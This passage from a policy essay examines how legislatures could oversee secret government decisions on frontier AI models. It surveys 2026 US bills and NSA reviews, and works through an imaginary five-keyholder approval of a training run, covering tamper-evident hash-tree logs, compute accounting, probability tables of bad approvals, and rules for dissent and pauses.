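| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Mandatory reviews of advanced AI | Energy Department |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Commerce Department |
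| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before release of an advanced model | Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Commerce Department |

The broader proposals would mainly strengthen the executive branch. A regulator who could block models would have to make many decisions on evidence too dangerous to publish, and would need overseers at least as much as the NSA does now. None of the proposals had become law by early December. If a bill has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

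### Facts that companies own

Unlike the CIA, an AI company has no general duty to keep a committee informed. Congress can subpoena a company's records, but it has to know what to ask for, as with the CIA's interrogation videotapes.

Legislators could get the evidence from officials who have tested the model, but Trump's order makes the companies' cooperation subject to "nondisclosure requirements". The order does not specify whether officials may share what they learn with Congress. A company might insist on strict terms to protect its trade secrets, and an agency might welcome them as an excuse to tell Congress less. Congress could settle this with one sentence in a statute, providing that no nondisclosure agreement with a company limits what officials may tell the committees.

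The government's control over these facts is also uncertain, because its classification rules do not cover information that a company produces and controls by itself. The Atomic Energy Act goes further, treating nuclear weapon designs as secret even when a private person works them out. Officials do not clearly have an equivalent law for code-breaking, which may be why the NSA asked companies to pause instead of ordering them to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted this, saying on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in cryptography.

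If the NSA requires clearances, engineers who are now bound only by a contract with their employer would also have legal duties of secrecy. But the 1998 whistleblower law might not cover them, so a cryptographer at a private laboratory could be prosecuted for telling an unauthorized person about a dangerous project, yet have no protected way to report it. Congress should extend that law's complaint procedure to these engineers by the time their secrecy duties take effect.

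Companies can also help overseers by complaining. Anthropic made the June directive public on the day it arrived, and four representatives were asking questions within a week. The cryptography pause, which the companies accepted, stayed out of the news for weeks, and the talks behind it had begun months earlier. When the company and the government agree, nobody alerts legislators, so they would have to ask regularly for a list of every model the NSA had examined, including those it had cleared.

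### Lobbyists and ten committees

In an AI review, a company stands to lose most of its revenue if officials say no, which is rarely true of covert operations. Companies began lobbying over Trump's AI review before it existed. An earlier draft of his order allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted to cut that to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Trump called off a signing planned for May 21, saying that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

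David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait. The Brennan Center says Sacks dropped his opposition once the window was cut to 30 days, and that some AI developers had made sizable donations to Trump or his projects while lobbying for regulatory exemptions. The length of the safety test seems to have come out of a negotiation in which the companies being tested had strong influence and legislators were, according to the Brennan Center, "missing in action". This doesn't prove that 30 days is too short.

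Legislators would face similar pressure if they had a say in particular models. Competitors would lobby them too, perhaps urging a committee to scrutinize a rival's training run. Publishing a log of companies' contacts with members and cleared staff would expose some of this lobbying, even if the technical evidence had to stay secret.

It is also unclear which committee companies would have to lobby. Covert action belongs to two committees, but the AI decisions of 2026 could concern at least ten:

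| Matter | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's secret reviews | Intelligence | Intelligence |
| Military uses of AI | Armed Services | Armed Services |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| CAISI's testing | Science | Commerce |
| CISA and critical infrastructure | Homeland Security | Homeland Security |

The House Homeland Security Committee's *Not If, But When* announced an open subcommittee hearing on AI and encryption for December 10. The four witnesses listed were two company executives, the head of an industry coalition and a fellow at a research institute. None came from the NSA or any other part of the government. Members can learn a lot from an open hearing about how to prepare hospitals and power companies for an attack, but those witnesses could hardly explain why officials had rejected a secret model.

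With responsibilities divided this way, each committee may see part of a decision and assume that another has seen the rest. The June directive began with a company's warning about a hacking risk and ended in an export license, so it fell under at least three rows of the table. Deeks's joint committee on AI would see the whole decision, but it might also come to favor AI as the old atomic energy committee favored atomic energy. More modestly, the committees could share a staff with security clearances, perhaps in the AI research office that O'Keefe proposes, to prepare a single file for all the committees entitled to read it.

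### Secrets that rivals can discover

AI decisions can also leave legislators little time. The June directive lasted 18 days, so even a 15-day notice period would have taken up most of the dispute. The government wanted to restrict a model already in public use, and it could reasonably have told legislators the same day. For the cryptography pause, by contrast, officials had months to consult Congress, and the work did not require an overnight answer.

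Delay can still do harm. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates held for cryptography, Anthropic would have lost about two-thirds of its lead. But Anthropic paused at the request of an intelligence agency, which weakens the argument that legislators are uniquely slow.

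Foreign developers also limit what American secrecy can achieve. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Some foreign cryptographers at American companies could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. The five senators wrote that one Chinese laboratory's share price nearly doubled while Anthropic was under export controls, and that buyers who fear sudden shutdowns may choose Chinese models. The share price could have risen for other reasons, but fear of shutdowns is a plausible reason for buyers to switch.

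The CIA can often keep an operation secret for decades if everyone involved stays quiet. A mathematical weakness is harder to keep secret because outsiders can find it on their own. Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses without the other's help, and a laboratory in another country might do the same. Overseers should therefore ask how long a dangerous fact is likely to stay secret and whether the people who could fix the problem already know about it. If rivals might find the weakness within months, a long official silence protects the public only if somebody uses the time to fix it.

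## A worked example: overseeing five keyholders who must approve a training run

The people, dates and probabilities in this example are imaginary, but the institutions it borrows from are real.

A government's cyber defense agency wants to train a model to find and repair flaws in the networks of hospitals and power companies. The run would occupy 50,000 chips for 90 days. The chips will not start until three of five keyholders sign. The five are a general, a treasury official, an engineer, a retired judge and a professor.

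On day 1 the agency sends them a 400-page classified file with a four-page summary. According to the summary, a smaller version of the model found 41 of the 50 flaws testers had planted in a copy of a hospital network. Page 212 describes another test, in which the same model matched nine out of ten anonymous online accounts to the people behind them. That skill helps trace hackers, but a government could also use it to identify its critics.

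The keyholders vote on day 14. The engineer and the judge refuse because the request does not limit who may use the finished model. The other three sign. If nothing stops it, the run starts on day 15 and ends on day 104.

### Notice to eight legislators

On day 14 the agency sends its summary and the result of the vote to eight legislative leaders. It briefs them on day 16, when the chips have already been running for a day. The leaders may question the briefers and talk to one another, but they may not bring staff or contact the two keyholders who refused.

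One leader asks whether the model could monitor citizens. An official replies that its purpose is defensive, which is true but doesn't answer the question. None of the eight knows about page 212.

A leader who is still worried can write to the president, ask for another briefing, or urge colleagues, without telling them why, to cut the agency's next budget. By day 104 the agency has its model. If the public hears about it, officials can say that eight leaders knew and none stopped it.

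### Consent by a cleared panel

Suppose instead that the legislature appoints a panel of seven, which must approve the run before it starts. On day 14 the panel receives the whole file and the two dissents. Its four cleared staff, two of them engineers, reach page 212 on day 17. The panel questions the engineer and the judge on day 20. Members may consult their staff and the keyholders, but nobody else in the legislature.

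A member who objects needs three more votes to refuse the run. On day 28 the panel approves it by five votes to two, on condition that the agency removes private messages from the training data and asks the panel again before using the model to identify anyone. The run starts on day 29, two weeks late.

The panel's refusal would have been final, so the agency has a good reason to accept conditions. But other legislators do not know the conditions, so they cannot tell if the agency breaks them. The five who voted yes also have a reason to defend the run later. An American panel could not consist of members of Congress or people they control, because of *Chadha* and the airport cases.

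### Review afterward by the full committee

Under the third design, legislators hear nothing until the run is over, but the agency and the keyholders must log every important record from day 1. On day 105, all 20 members of a committee and their cleared staff can open the log and question the keyholders and the agency's engineers.

The staff find page 212 within a week. They also find that on day 60 the agency added a collection of private messages that it had not mentioned in its request. An objector can now call for hearings, a law restricting the model's use, or a smaller budget. These members know far more than the eight leaders did, but the model already exists and the agency may have copied it.

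They also have to trust that nobody rewrote the records before day 105.

### How a log reveals tampering

Ordinary computer logs are weak evidence. They exist mainly to help developers fix faults, and nothing guarantees that they are complete or unaltered (*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, 2026). A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by combining hashes in a tree (transparency.dev, *Verifiable data structures*).

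Take a log with four records: the request, the test file, the votes and the order to start.

1. Software hashes each record separately.
2. It hashes the first two results together, and the last two together.
3. It hashes those two results into a single top hash, which the overseers save.

If someone changes the votes, the hash of the votes changes, and so does every hash above it, up to the top one. To prove that the votes are unchanged, the log's operator gives an overseer the votes, the hash of the start order, and the combined hash of the first two records. The overseer can then recalculate the top hash without reading the other three records.

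Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of 80 million records needs about 27 hashes. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, report that their prototype proved a record's place in a log of that size with 3 kilobytes of data. An older method might have needed 800 megabytes. The prototype handled 1,750 records a second on one processor core, which is more than enough for a board's decisions. Recording everything that 50,000 chips do would be harder, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes high-speed logging of this kind as a continuing research problem.

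The method detects tampering only if somebody checks the log. Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest but at least one auditor is honest. A dishonest operator could show the keyholders one log and legislators another. The auditors must therefore compare their saved top hashes and demand proof that each new version of the log extends the previous one. In the example, the committee's staff and all five keyholders should save the top hash every day.

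A log also can't show that a record was true when someone entered it. Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) acknowledge this limit in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, which presents a design for overseeing court-ordered surveillance. American judges often seal such orders temporarily, then forget to unseal them. Under the design, judges, police and companies would post a cryptographic commitment to each secret document on a public ledger, and the public could ask for the document when its seal expired. Keyholders could similarly publish hashes of their sealed reasons.

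Missing records are easier to catch than false ones. Petrie and colleagues describe "compute accounting", in which the work recorded in a log must add up to a data center's total capacity. In the example, 50,000 chips running for 90 days provide 108 million chip-hours. If the log accounts for only 97 million, the agency has to explain how it used the other 11 million, which is about nine days of work for all 50,000 chips.

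Compute accounting would require trustworthy records from the chips themselves, and current tools are far from providing them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a system that produces signed records of a training job that an outsider can verify, but its prototype handles only fairly simple models that classify images or make predictions from tables.

### How often would a bad run get through?

Suppose the keyholders should refuse the run, but each has an independent 0.2 probability of approving it. The chance that exactly three approve is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12 percent. Adding the chances of four approvals (0.64 percent) and five (0.03 percent) gives about a 5.8 percent chance that at least three approve.

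If all five keyholders follow one patron, such as a president who appointed them, the board is wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as the patron alone would be. The same is true if only three follow the patron, since three is a majority. If two follow the patron and the other three decide independently, the board is wrong about 10 percent of the time.

If the eight legislators understand the problem half the time, and can then stop the run 40 percent of the time, they stop 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, of the bad runs that the board approves. The chance that a bad run goes ahead falls from 5.8 to 4.6 percent with independent keyholders, and from 20 to 16 percent with a patron. A consent panel that understood the problem equally often, and refused consent whenever it did, would halve the original figures to 2.9 and 10 percent. Review afterward would not change the chance for this run, though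 keyholders who expected it might be more careful.

| Assumptions | Independent keyholders | One patron |
|---|---|---|
| No overseers | 5.8% | 20% |
| Notice, as above | 4.6% | 16% |
| Notice, but legislators understand 90% of the time | 3.7% | 12.8% |
| Notice, but they can stop 90% of the runs they understand to be bad | 3.2% | 11% |
| Notice, with both at 90% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| Notice, but each keyholder (or the patron) errs only 10% of the time | 0.7% | 8% |
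| Notice, but the board needs four signatures | 0.5% | 16% |

The effects of the legislators' understanding and power multiply, so improving one helps only modestly while the other stays low. The keyholders' independence matters more than either. Legislators would have to stop 71 percent of the bad approvals made by a board with a patron to lower its rate of bad approvals to the 5.8 percent of an independent board without overseers.

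Requiring a fourth signature protects very well against independent mistakes but doesn't protect against a patron. It also blocks more safe runs. If each keyholder approves a safe run 90 percent of the time, a three-signature rule rejects about 1 percent of safe runs and a four-signature rule rejects about 8 percent.

The assumption that legislators understand half the time is optimistic if they read only the agency's summary, because they will tend to miss what the keyholders missed. If they caught one in ten of the keyholders' mistakes, notice would reduce the 5.8 percent only to 5.6 percent.

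### Getting a dissent to legislators

Under the notice design, the legislators could not contact the two people who best understood the danger. By contrast, under a provision in the U.S. Code (2023), a member of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may make recommendations to Congress after informing the secretary of defense, and does not need the secretary's permission. A dissenting keyholder could have the same right.

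The complaint procedure for intelligence employees is a worse model because complaints pass through the official in charge. The Justice Department's *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the complaint about President Trump's call with a foreign leader did not concern an intelligence activity, so the director of national intelligence did not have to forward it. Congress has since made the inspector general the only person in the executive branch who may decide whether a complaint is urgent, according to the U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*.

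That did not prevent another long delay. In May 2025, someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The Gang of Eight did not receive it until February 2, 2026, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The complaint was heavily redacted, and Gabbard's office cited executive privilege in refusing to provide the full intelligence report behind it. Three weeks later, the complainant was still waiting for the required instructions on how to contact Congress securely.

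The complaint may have been weak. Newsday (2026) reported that one inspector general found its main accusation did not appear credible, and that her successor said he would have judged it not urgent, in which case legislators would never have received it. He also called the underlying report the "most sensitive to date" in any such complaint, according to KRDO. But a 90-day training run that began when the complainant came forward would have ended about five months before any legislator could judge the complaint's merit.

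A keyholder's dissent should therefore go straight to the committees' secure office on the day of the vote. Other rules worth copying come from the law on inspectors general. An agency may not refuse an inspector general a document merely because it is highly classified, and an inspector general who cannot get important documents must report this to the committees immediately. The U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community* also lets people who complain tell the committees that they have done so and when, so legislators at least know that a complaint exists and can ask where it is.

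### Pauses and emergencies

A dissent is of little use if the run finishes before anyone has considered it. In federal contracting, when a losing bidder files a protest with the Government Accountability Office, the agency must generally stop work on the contract until the office decides, which takes up to 100 days. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* notes that protests delay purchases and take up officials' time, but that Congress has considered them worthwhile.

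An agency can override the pause if it finds "urgent and compelling circumstances". One agency did so a few weeks into a pause in December 2023, according to a court opinion published by FindLaw. In March 2026 the agency that trains federal law enforcement officers took only two days to do it, PubKGroup reports. Both agencies may have had good reasons, but when a pause is this easy to override, an objector can't be very sure it will hold.

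Congress also gets time to review large arms sales. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024), the president must give 15 or 30 days' formal notice, depending on the buyer. By custom, the State Department consults the foreign affairs committees 20 to 40 days before that, and it generally waits if a senior member places a hold on the sale. Congress has never blocked a sale by passing a resolution of disapproval, so much of its influence comes from delay.

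A hold can delay an arms sale. In mid-September, Everett and Mueller's *Shaheen holds up $2.8B arms sale to Israel* (2026) reported that Senator Jeanne Shaheen had been blocking the sale since July 2026. But the secretary of state could bypass the review by declaring an emergency, according to ABC News' *Top Democrat places hold on Trump administration’s plan to sell heavy bombs* (2026). The administration defied two holds in 2025, and emergency waivers are becoming more common, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*.

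The law should therefore require a pause on training runs, and any emergency exception should expire. In the example, the keyholders could let an urgent run start immediately, but only for seven days. On the eighth day, the chips would stop unless the usual waiting period had ended. Engineers routinely save a model's progress during training, so they could resume the run later without starting over.

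Deciding what should trigger the pause is harder. An American court might strike down a pause that members of Congress could impose, since a court has already rejected the airport board that could only delay decisions. A pause triggered by dissenting keyholders would be legally safer. If the keyholders were independent, it would also catch most wrongly approved runs, because 88 percent of them would pass by three votes to two.

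If the keyholders share a patron, though, a bad run passes five to nothing. Every run therefore needs a short wait, which should lengthen only if at least two keyholders dissent. If each keyholder wrongly refuses a safe run 10 percent of the time, about 40 percent of safe runs would pass with at least one dissent, but only 7 percent would pass with two.

### The combined design and its costs

The rules below apply these lessons to the example. The cost of a pause is based on an assumed $2 an hour for each idle chip, and the leak figures are based on the earlier assumption of a 1 percent yearly risk per reader.

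| Feature | Rule | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to records | Legislators' staff can read the whole file and the log from day 1 | A secure site, and more people who know hazardous details |
| Cleared technical staff | Six people, chosen by both parties | About £740,000 a year at the British committee's average, probably more for AI engineers |
| Right to dissent | A keyholder's written reasons reach the committees' secure office on the day of the vote | Less candid discussion among keyholders, who may start writing for an audience |
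| Automatic widening | Eight leaders hear on day 14; all 40 members of two committees hear by day 44, or at once after two dissents | The yearly risk of a leak by these legislators rises from 8% to 33% |
| Pause | Ten days for every run, 30 after two dissents | $24 million for each ten days |
| Emergency rule | Seven days' permission without waiting | A real emergency may last longer, and officials may invent one |

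The dates matter because the run is short. A 180-day review like the one for Gang of Eight notices would come about three months after this run ended. Congress gets 90 days to review a nuclear cooperation agreement, according to ABC News' *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal* (2026), but waiting that long here would double the time needed to get a model. The agency could avoid much of the delay from a shorter pause by applying while its chips were still busy with other work.

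Under these rules, the legislators' staff find page 212 before the keyholders vote. Because two keyholders dissent on day 14, the chips stay off until day 44 and both committees are brought in at once. Legislators still have no veto, but the vote was three to two, so they need to change only one signer's mind. If permissions last 30 days, legislators can try again at each renewal.

The agency might also discover during training that the model is much better at identifying people than the agency predicted in its request. Under arms sales law, if a weapon becomes more capable than the original notice described, the president must report the change at least 45 days before delivery, and a large enough upgrade counts as a new sale. Keyholders could likewise treat an unexpected ability as a new request.

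If the combined design raised the legislators' chance of understanding a bad run to 80 percent and their chance of then stopping it to 70 percent, they would stop 56 percent of the bad runs that the board approved. The chance of a bad run going ahead would fall to 2.5 percent with independent keyholders and 8.8 percent with a patron. Those improvements are guesses, and a patron who also led the legislature's majority could make them much smaller.

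Changing who appoints the keyholders might do almost as much for very little money. If the patron could choose only two of the five, and the other three were independent, the chance of a bad run going ahead would fall from 20 to about 10 percent, even without any legislative review. Adding the combined design would lower it to about 4.6 percent.
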